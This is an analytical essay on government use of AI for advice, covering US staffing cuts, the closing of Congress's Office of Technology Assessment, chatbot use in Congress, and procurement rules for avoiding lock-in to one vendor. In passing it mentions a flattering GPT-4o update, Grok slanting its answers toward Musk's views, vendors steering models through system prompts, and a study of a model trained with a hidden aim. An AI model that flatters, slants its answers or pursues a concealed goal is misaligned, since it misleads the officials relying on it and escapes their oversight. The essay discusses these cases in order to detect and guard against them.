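The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, examined the experience lost through the Deferred Resignation Program. It matched 20,557 people who left through the programme with new hires in the same occupation and the same part of the agency. In 8,642 cases the replacement arrived before the experienced employee had formally left. The new hires started an average of 1.4 grades lower than the people they replaced, and about 63% had never worked for the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations,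 Analysis Finds*.

OPM disputed the findings and said that agencies had not replaced around 85% of the leavers, as reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). That is consistent with the study's count of 20,557 replacements, which is about 15% of everyone who took the offer. Neither figure is reassuring for independent advice, because most jobs were left unfilled and the replacements were usually junior and new to government. However, the study covers all kinds of work, and a match by occupation does not prove that the new person does the old job.

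Most of the documented damage is in public services. Average telephone waits at the tax agency rose 75% from the 2025 filing season. Banner and Backbone's *The Government Cut People First. Here’s What the Record Shows It Cost*, a newsletter investigation, compared 12 federal failures with official reports and found that the reports tied only two to lost capacity. These were a backlog of paper tax returns and the failure of the disaster agency's helpline, which left up to 84% of calls unanswered after the Texas floods of July 2025. Officials at the disaster agency said they had earlier cut the helpline's reserve staff by about half.

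The evidence on advice is mostly testimony, perhaps because an auditor can count unanswered calls but not warnings that nobody gave. Former diplomats told Hansler that the layoffs had emptied whole offices that could have advised on the war with Iran. One of her sources, Erik Holmgren, had directed an office that worked on energy security in the Middle East and Asia. The department's spokesman, Tommy Pigott, responded that the cuts had no negative effect and had made the department faster. The former officials have reason to value their own work, and Pigott has reason to defend his employer. To show that the cuts did harm, an independent review would have to find a particular decision, work out what the missing staff knew, and show that this knowledge would have changed the result.

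### The claim that smaller teams with AI advise as well

The consultancy Deloitte argues that combining human judgement with AI can lead to sounder decisions, and that automating routine tasks frees officials for more complex ones. IT Brew notes that this would help any organisation short of staff. The Los Angeles experiment gives the idea some support, because accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer many more questions correctly. But every question had a known answer, and the caseworkers never had to notice that a question left something out.

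In the reviewer example, cutting a department's reviewers from four to two increases the chance that nobody points out the missing option from 28% to 53%. To bring it back to 28%, a model would have to catch about 47% of the omissions that both remaining reviewers miss. A model from a different vendor might manage that if it had the department's old files and an instruction to look for missing options. If the department instead uses the model that wrote the briefing, and that model catches only 5% of those omissions, the chance of missing the option is still about 51%.

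AI could also help by giving the two remaining reviewers more time. To make up for the two lost reviewers, each would need to raise their chance of noticing the omission and speaking up from 27% to about 47%. Faster drafting might make that possible if the department let them spend the time saved on checking, but a department that had just lost half its reviewers would be more likely to give them the other two people's work.

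A fair test would give the same policy problems to full-sized teams without AI and half-sized teams with it. The researchers would remove an important option from the background papers and count how often each kind of team proposed it anyway.

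## How Congress lost in-house expertise after 1995

The US Congress has far fewer researchers and committee staff to help it question the executive branch than it had in the 1980s. It made the sharpest cuts in the mid-1990s, long before it had AI. Its remaining staff now use some of the same AI models as the agencies they oversee.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they could not judge the technical programmes that presidents asked them to fund. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" for expert advice. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the benefits and harms of new technology. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, gives a detailed history.

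A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies and appointed its director. Studies usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's staff, contractors and outside panels decided what the study should cover, gathered evidence and sent a draft to other experts for review. The final report set out Congress's options without recommending one.

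A full study could take 18 months or more. For its last decade, OTA was legally limited to 143 employees, though it also relied heavily on contractors. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, and it produced about 750 reports, papers and other documents in all.

### The dispute over missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against ballistic missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Congress had to decide how much to spend on it, and the experts closest to the technology worked for the programme or for government laboratories.

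OTA hired a physicist, Ashton Carter, to examine the proposed space weapons. His 1984 paper concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy. Experts from the SDI office and Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned its technical accuracy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit SDI and said the paper disclosed highly sensitive information. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage called the three unsympathetic to missile defence.

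Congress continued to fund SDI but gave it less money than Reagan requested. Many scientists outside government shared Carter's doubts, so it is hard to say how much difference OTA made. But legislators got a technical opinion from outside the programme, and they could read the objections to it. The dispute also hurt OTA. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted".

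### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed on 29 September 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own spending, accepted that OTA had "good, solid professionals". But he argued that other bodies could do the same work, including the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which researches questions for members. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, later complained that OTA's reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Others suspected OTA of partisanship. Democrats controlled the House for almost all of OTA's existence, and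 the journalist Donald Lambro claimed in a 1980 book that OTA's studies matched the views of Senator Ted Kennedy.

The complaint that OTA was slow was fair, although it also gave briefings and testimony during its long studies. The claim that it duplicated work done elsewhere looks weaker in hindsight. Senator Daniel Inouye had objected that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. After OTA closed, Congress requested more studies from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The House had voted to transfer OTA's functions to CRS, but a Senate committee thought this would damage CRS, and the transfer never happened.

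### Smaller staffs since the 1980s

OTA was a small part of the reduction. These figures for full-time staff come from Brookings' *Congressional Staff and Operating Expenses* (2019):

| | 1985 | 1993 | 1995 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 2,146 | 2,147 | 1,266 | 1,272 | 1,164 |
| Senate committees | 1,178 | 994 | 796 | 957 | 951 |
| CRS | 860 | 835 | 746 | 700 | 609 |
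| GAO | 5,042 | 4,958 | 4,342 | 3,215 | 2,989 |
| OTA | 143 | 143 | Closed | Closed | Closed |

House committees lost 41% of their staff between 1993 and 1995, and staffing did not return to its 1993 level in the later years of this data series. Party leaders' combined staff in the two chambers, however, grew from 262 in 1985 to 374 in 2015.

GAO's staff grew again after 2015 but is now shrinking. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, reports 3,556 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025 and 3,353 in 2026. GAO's 2027 request would pay for 3,210. MeriTalk reported that a House subcommittee voted in June 2025 to cut GAO's budget by 48%, and that Democrats on the panel blamed the cut on White House anger at GAO's investigations into withheld spending. Congress kept the budget flat instead, but pay and other costs rose.

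The staffing figures do not prove that committees came to rely more on agencies and lobbyists, although that might be expected once they had fewer experts of their own. Members complained of dependence on the executive before OTA existed, and House committees still had far more staff in 1995 than the 702 they had in 1970. Party leaders were also gaining staff, so committees might have lost influence for other reasons.

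Because the cuts were uneven, researchers could test whether they made committees more dependent on outsiders. Between 1993 and 1995 the House commerce committee went from 140 staff to 67, while the committee that oversees government operations went from 86 to 75. If the cuts increased dependence, the commerce committee should afterwards have taken more of its bill text and witnesses from lobbyists and agencies than the other committee did. Researchers would have to allow for the committees' different subjects, since industry has more reason to lobby about commerce.

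### Attempts at repair

GAO has come closest to replacing OTA. In 2002, Congress paid for a pilot study in which GAO consulted 35 outside experts about using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Between 2019 and April 2026, it published or began more than 40 assessments, eight of them on AI. It also publishes two-page summaries of new technologies, which partly answers the old complaint that assessments took too long.

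Fellowships bring experts into Congress, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress, a newer programme, does the same for technologists. Outside organisations usually pay the fellows. Fellows can help an office understand one bill, but many leave just as they learn how Congress works.

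The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it and appointing a board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* argues for bringing OTA back. Wilson's (2026) *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* proposes two smaller steps: a six-person House office to train staff in AI, and a $650,000 fund for Congress's support agencies to test AI tools. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology.

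Britain's Parliament chose a cheaper model, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989. The office is best known for short, peer-reviewed briefings that do not recommend a policy. MPs, peers and outside experts sit on its board. Short briefings are easier to finish before a vote, but they cannot examine a weapons programme in as much depth as OTA's reports could.

### AI tools in the House and Senate

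The House banned the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, and in 2024 it banned Microsoft's Copilot for fear that House data would leak, according to GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school*. But by 2025 it was buying 6,000 Copilot licences. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that about half were in use by August 2026.

| | House | Senate |
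|---|---|---|
| Approved assistants | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Expected uses | Internal work without sensitive data; letters to constituents and talking points if a manager agrees | Drafting, summaries, talking points, briefings, research and analysis |
| Main limits | No constituents' personal data, deepfakes, personnel decisions or final versions of legislation | Staff should not enter personal or physical security information |

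The Senate's list of uses comes from a March 2026 memo about Copilot, which 404 Media published in full in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* describes the House's September 2024 rules on managers' approval.

Senate offices do not pay for these tools, but it is unclear whether OneGov's discounts apply to Congress, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The Senate had not authorised AI agents by September 2026, and its chat tools cannot search its files or email on their own (NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026)).

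Neither chamber publishes its full rules, and many staff do not know them. The Washington Post found nobody who could name a case of the House or Senate formally disciplining a staffer for breaking them. In summer 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of a defence amendment, including the words "Claude responded". This did not break House rules, and readers would not have known a model was involved without those words.

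### When an agency and its overseers ask the same model

Suppose the Agriculture Department uses ChatGPT to draft a rule on meat imports from countries with foot-and-mouth disease. The draft compares a national ban with a regional one but omits the option of accepting meat from vaccinated herds. An aide on the committee that oversees the department then pastes the rule into ChatGPT and asks what is wrong with it.

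The model lists problems with food prices, trade law and enforcement. The aide turns the list into hearing questions and asks for witnesses, and the model suggests an economist, a trade lawyer and a retailer. This part is realistic, since a Republican aide told The Washington Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and help write questions. Meanwhile, the department asks ChatGPT what the committee is likely to ask, and its officials rehearse the answers. The hearing might look thorough even though nobody mentions vaccination.

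The committee would also be too confident in a clean result, because it would look the same whether or not the check was independent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one rule in five has a serious omission. If an independent check finds 60% of these omissions and raises no false alarms, a rule that passes still has about a 9% chance of having one. If a check with the department's model finds only 10%, the chance is about 18%, barely below the 20% chance before any check.

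The House's limits wouldn't prevent this, because they mainly cover private data and the final wording of bills. An aide could use Claude instead, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. GAO might provide a more independent check, although it also plans to use more AI in its audits.

Congress has protections that a minister reading three briefings may lack. Agencies normally publish proposed rules for public comment, so a vaccine manufacturer could point out the missing option, unless the department treats the rule as an emergency and skips that step. Members of the opposing party have a reason to look for flaws. A committee can also demand documents and question the department's vets under oath.

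Congress could also ask which model the department used. The National Archives has told agencies to keep records of AI use that they rely on to make decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In autumn 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a briefing on the president's use of chatbots and on how it keeps records of that use. They cited reports that he had asked Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. As members of the minority, they cannot issue a subpoena on their own.

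### The case for AI in an understaffed legislature

Refusing to use AI would not bring back the experts Congress has lost. People involved in House operations told The Washington Post that Congress needs AI tools to keep pace with the executive branch, which is adopting AI quickly. Lobbyists and advocacy groups already use AI agents to follow legislation and contact Congress, according to Keeping Pace, a POPVOX Foundation newsletter. A committee aide who has to read a long rule before a hearing the next day may have no expert to ask, and without an AI model might rely on a lobbyist's summary.

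The time savings so far look modest. One House press secretary estimated that AI saved her three or four hours a week. If everyone on the 2015 House committee staff saved four hours of a 40-hour week, the time saved would equal the work of about 116 people. Those committees had lost 982 jobs since 1985. Agencies are also saving time with AI, so Congress might do more work without catching up with them.

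The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has tested AI on bill summaries for years but still has a backlog of thousands of bills. In March 2026 the acting Librarian of Congress asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, while saying that CRS could not tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson objects that no AI system can meet that standard, so the platform would go unused. Her objection is probably right for bill summaries, because an analyst can check a summary against the bill. The standard is easier to defend for CRS's policy advice, because many offices may rely on the same memo and few have anyone who could spot an error in it.

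## Contract rules and the use of several vendors

A congressional aide can ask whether a department relied on a faulty model, but only the department can make the vendor explain what changed, and only if its contract requires an explanation. Since April 2025, the US government has issued three sets of rules on what these contracts must contain. The rules give agencies more power over each vendor but do little to stop several departments from getting advice from the same model.

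### Rules against lock-in

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the first set of rules, M-25-22, on 3 April 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires AI contracts to include terms that keep the cost of switching vendors down, such as data and models that an agency can move elsewhere, clear prices, and rights to any code the vendor writes for the agency. OMB also suggests that agencies favour bidders who avoid minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts, but it does not forbid either.

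Agencies must be able to test a model regularly, for instance every three or six months. Their own independent tests must use questions that resemble real work, and the vendor should not be able to see them. If the agriculture department's test included a question on how long foot-and-mouth virus survives in chilled meat, it could catch an update that got the figure wrong. For updates, the memorandum only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet their standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails.

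The timing also limited its effect. M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. GSA had already announced the $1 prices for ChatGPT and Claude that August. The rules also apply when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract, but by then its staff may have built a year's work around the model. The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

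Britain has no equivalent written for AI. Its general Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, covers most large public contracts. For most contracts worth over £5 million, a department must publish at least three performance indicators and report on them every year. A department could make accuracy on its own test questions one of these. But the Act does not require a vendor to announce a new model, so the department has to negotiate that. The Act also lets a department buy more from its existing supplier without a competition if a different product would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. This exception is sensible for spare parts, but with AI it makes staying with a vendor easier to justify as the department becomes more locked in.

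### The "unbiased AI" rules

President Trump signed the second set of rules, an executive order, on 23 July 2025. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives examples of the problem, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in its pictures. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model's answers must be accurate and make any uncertainty clear. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and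 have to pay for removing its model.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions that December. Agencies must ask each vendor for its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and anything a reseller has added. These optional items are more useful against steering because they could reveal an instruction that officials would otherwise never see. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

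Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors mostly evaluate themselves, and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most of the big developers already had contracts, so this qualification applies to them. She also complains that users report bad answers to the vendor, which then decides whether to act. This criticism is partly unfair, since agencies must also set up their own reporting process. But neither process requires agencies to share reports with one another, so three departments could each report the same wrong figure without learning that the others had found it too.

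### GSA's clause and its two drafts

The third set is a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which GSA put into effect on 19 October 2026 on its third attempt. The first draft came out in March, soon after the government's break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Under the March draft, which is reproduced in full in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a model could not refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and the government could use it for "any lawful Government purpose". The June draft dropped that broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

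Mondaq (2026) and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, trace most of the other changes:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those for AI capabilities | Any in which a language model processes government data | Those in which a language model is a material part of the purchase and handles government data |
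| Foreign AI | Banned | Ban removed | Contractor must maximise use of US systems |
| Ideology | Commercial efforts to keep the model neutral | Duty to keep it neutral, with a ban on adding bias through training or prompts | Reasonable efforts to make it accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

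Five parts of the final clause matter most for advice:

- **Changes.** The contractor must give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the model.
- **Retired models.** When a developer announces that it is retiring a model, the contractor has five business days to pass this on.
- **Export.** Agencies must be able to take their data out in open or standard formats.
- **Foreign governments.** The contractor must disclose changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its rules.
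- **Testing.** The government may run its own automated tests and suspend the model whenever it likes.

The first three come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and the fourth from MeriTalk.

A month's notice would give an agency time to put its test questions to the new model before officials rely on it. It would probably not have helped with the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, because OpenAI regarded that update as subtle and a contractor might not have considered it material. The clause also requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days about changes that make a model noticeably more biased or less truthful. But the GPT-4o update lasted only about five days, and Grok's faulty instructions in July 2025 lasted 16 hours, so a minister deciding on an import ban at the time could have acted before the notice arrived.

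When an agency orders ChatGPT through Carahsoft, the notice also has to pass from OpenAI to Carahsoft, then to the contracting officer, and then to the people who write briefings.

The right to export data solves only part of the lock-in problem Garland described. At the end of a contract, the vendor must delete fine-tuned weights and embeddings made for the agency unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The agency keeps its documents and conversations but has to rebuild the assistant that used them.

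The clause applies automatically only to new solicitations. GSA lets contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts, but planned to start adding it on 6 November to its main catalogue, which includes the OneGov deals (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, before formal rulemaking, so it could still change.

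### Who decides what counts as ideology

Although GSA removed most of the language about neutrality, the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". There is a good argument for allowing these tests, because a vendor could slant what every official reads. Grok 4, for example, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. Without a right to test, an agency would have to rely on the vendor's assurance that its model was neutral. The 2025 order also applies only to what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to everyone else.

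The opposite worry is that an administration could use the same tests to shape what every official is told. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but says that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still sees a way for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

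Suppose the president has said publicly that he wants the import ban, and an official asks a model how to enforce it. The model adds that the ban will raise food prices. A tester could call that warning unsolicited ideological content, even though giving it is part of a good adviser's job. A vendor that feared suspension might then train the model to stop volunteering such points, even if the government never cancelled a contract. Every department using the model would lose the same warning.

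Hickok gives a reason to doubt that the government will apply the rules evenly. A coalition that included her organisation told OMB that Grok broke the order's principles, citing outputs that made claims about "white genocide" and cast doubt on the Holocaust, but the administration kept expanding its use of Grok.

I think the government should keep the right to test models, because it has few other ways of detecting a slanted one. The weak point is that the March draft let GSA withhold its test questions and methods even from the vendor. Some secrecy is necessary, since vendors could train their models on published questions, but GSA could publish each set once it had stopped using it. The disclosure rules also have an odd gap, because a contractor must report changes it made to please a foreign government but not changes it made to please the American one.

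### Four ways to depend less on one vendor

Contract terms make it easier to watch a vendor and to leave it. They matter more if the government has somewhere else to go. It has four main options, which it can combine:

| Threat | Several vendors on one platform | A tested replacement in reserve | Open-weight model run by government | Publicly built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Helps | Helps | Helps, but government pays for computers and staff | Same, plus the cost of training |
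| Withdrawal | Helps if only one vendor leaves | Helps | Helps a great deal | Helps a great deal |
| Vendor steering | Helps if someone compares answers | Only after someone finds it | Stops later changes, but not earlier ones | Removes the vendor, but government could steer |
| Shared error | Helps a little | Only after someone finds it | Helps only alongside other models | Helps only alongside other models |
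| Misaligned model | Helps if the models' aims differ | Only after someone finds it | Easier to inspect | Easiest to inspect |

These are judgements rather than measurements. No published study seems to have compared the four in working governments.

USAi offers models from several vendors on one platform, and so does GenAI.mil now that ChatGPT and Grok have joined Gemini. Staff can change models in minutes, so no vendor can raise its price far above the others'. But whoever runs the platform can remove a vendor from every agency at once, as GSA did with Anthropic. The Pentagon's broader move to a mix of suppliers was a response to the dispute with Anthropic, and it protects the department from one company's refusal. It may also narrow the choice of vendors, because the mix favours companies that accept the "all lawful uses" wording.

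An agency can use one model every day and still have a tested replacement ready if it keeps its prompts in its own software, exports its data regularly and tries out a rival once or twice a year. In the earlier example of lock-in, a switching cost of $2 million let the vendor charge up to $1 million a year more than its rival. If preparation cut the switching cost to $400,000, the vendor could charge at most $200,000 a year more, so preparing would be worthwhile even if it cost several hundred thousand dollars a year. The Pentagon, which had no replacement ready, took most of a year to move away from Claude.

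A reserve vendor doesn't help with an error that nobody has noticed, because the agency will keep using the faulty model until it has a reason to switch.

**Open-weight models.** The Swiss government's GovGPT runs on a model whose weights Meta has published. A government that has its own copy can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices, goes out of business or falls under an export ban. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that such models help users avoid lock-in. Many signatories stand to gain from wider use of these models. Nvidia, for example, publishes open models and sells the chips that run them.

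An agency that has a model's weights cannot tell from them what the developer did before releasing them. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the teams that found the hidden aim had both the weights and the training data, and most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private. GSA's clause does not require contractors to pass its rules on foreign control down to "fully open" models, whose code and training data are also public, but it makes no such exception for models released with only their weights.

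The small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested made very different mistakes from the frontier models, but they also made many more.

**Publicly built models.** In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, using a public supercomputer. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which its makers published along with the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. An outside auditor could therefore have the kind of access the successful teams had in the hidden-aim experiment.

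Apertus was not as capable as the best commercial models when it came out, and the Swiss government's own assistant was still running on Meta's model, according to AlgorithmWatch's April 2026 study. A public model is also trained on much of the same web text as other models, so it could repeat the same outdated figure about the virus. A government that told every department to use it would create another monoculture, controlled by the government whose decisions the advice is supposed to test. Apertus has some protection because universities built it and anyone can examine it, but a ministry could still slant its answers with a system prompt.

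### Three vendors and one opinion

Buying from three vendors gives officials a choice of models. It does not ensure that any particular decision draws on more than one of them. Suppose that each of the three departments in the import ban case has access to three models and uses one. The table shows how often they would end up with different ones:

| How officials choose | All three use the same model | Two use the same model | Each uses a different model |
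|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is equally popular | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| 80% use the default, 10% use each of the others | 51% | 44% | 5% |

The 80% figure is invented, but people often stay with whichever tool opens first. A government could report that it had three vendors while half of its decisions involving three departments relied on one model. The problem is worse if the minister's office uses a single model to summarise the three departments' papers, because that model can drop the same option from all of them.

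Assigning a different vendor to each department would guarantee that three models were used for the import ban decision, but it would not guarantee independent advice, because models from different companies share many of their errors. It would also leave each department with only one vendor for the many decisions it makes alone. None of the American rules described above requires an agency to find out which models other agencies used for the same decision.

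### Practices that could produce a second opinion

A department could use one model to draft and another to review. The reviewer would work best if it saw the evidence before the draft. It could use the original reports to list the options for controlling the disease, and an official could then check which ones the draft left out.

The results in Hossain and colleagues' paper suggest how much this might help. If two models had the 92% accuracy and 0.56 error correlation of the frontier models in that test, the second would catch about 40% of the first model's errors, while an equally accurate reviewer with unrelated errors would catch 92%. That is a worthwhile improvement for very little money, but the second model would be far from an independent check. The figures come from choosing between two answers, and nobody has published a similar test on government briefings.

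Where possible, the official in each department should form a view before opening the model. They could write down a provisional recommendation, the main reason for it and how confident they are. The Spanish experiment on judging guilt supports this order. If three officials began with different views on the import ban and all favoured it after consulting the model, the minister could see from the notes that the model might have influenced them. Across hundreds of decisions, the notes would also provide some of the evidence now missing about how far AI advice changes officials' conclusions. The system should record when each note is written, because the practice will fail if officials write their notes afterwards to match the final paper.

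With logs, analysts can trace a mistake after somebody finds it. If the survival figure turned out to be wrong, an analyst could search all three departments' logs and find every briefing that had used it. The National Archives has started to set out which materials agencies must keep, and its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers how to decide whether inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. GSA's clause also helps, because it requires a system that searches for documents or works in several steps to provide a summary of the steps it recorded. According to MeriTalk, this summary does not include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

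One change to the clause could make tracing harder. The March draft counted logs and metadata as government data, but Mondaq reports that the final version excludes them from the definition of a model's outputs. An agency should therefore make sure its contract entitles it to know which version of a model answered each question. However, logging may discourage officials from asking awkward questions, and a foreign spy who obtained a complete set of logs would learn what the government was worried about. Limiting who can search the logs would reduce both problems.

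All of these practices need people who understand the subject. Under M-25-22, agencies are expected to assemble teams of specialists for AI purchases and monitor the results, but many agencies have lost staff. A government could protect a small number of expert posts, such as a chief vet, a senior statistician and a few regional intelligence analysts. These experts would see the original evidence, attach a signed note to any submission in their field, and be able to appeal to an independent board if they were dismissed for it. Schedule Policy/Career instead weakens job protection for the career staff it covers.

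No one has run a trial of protected posts, and they could shelter an expert who is out of date or stubborn. The best evidence for them is the Energy Department's dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes, but that dissent did not change the intelligence estimate's conclusion. A minister could likewise overrule a protected expert who is right.
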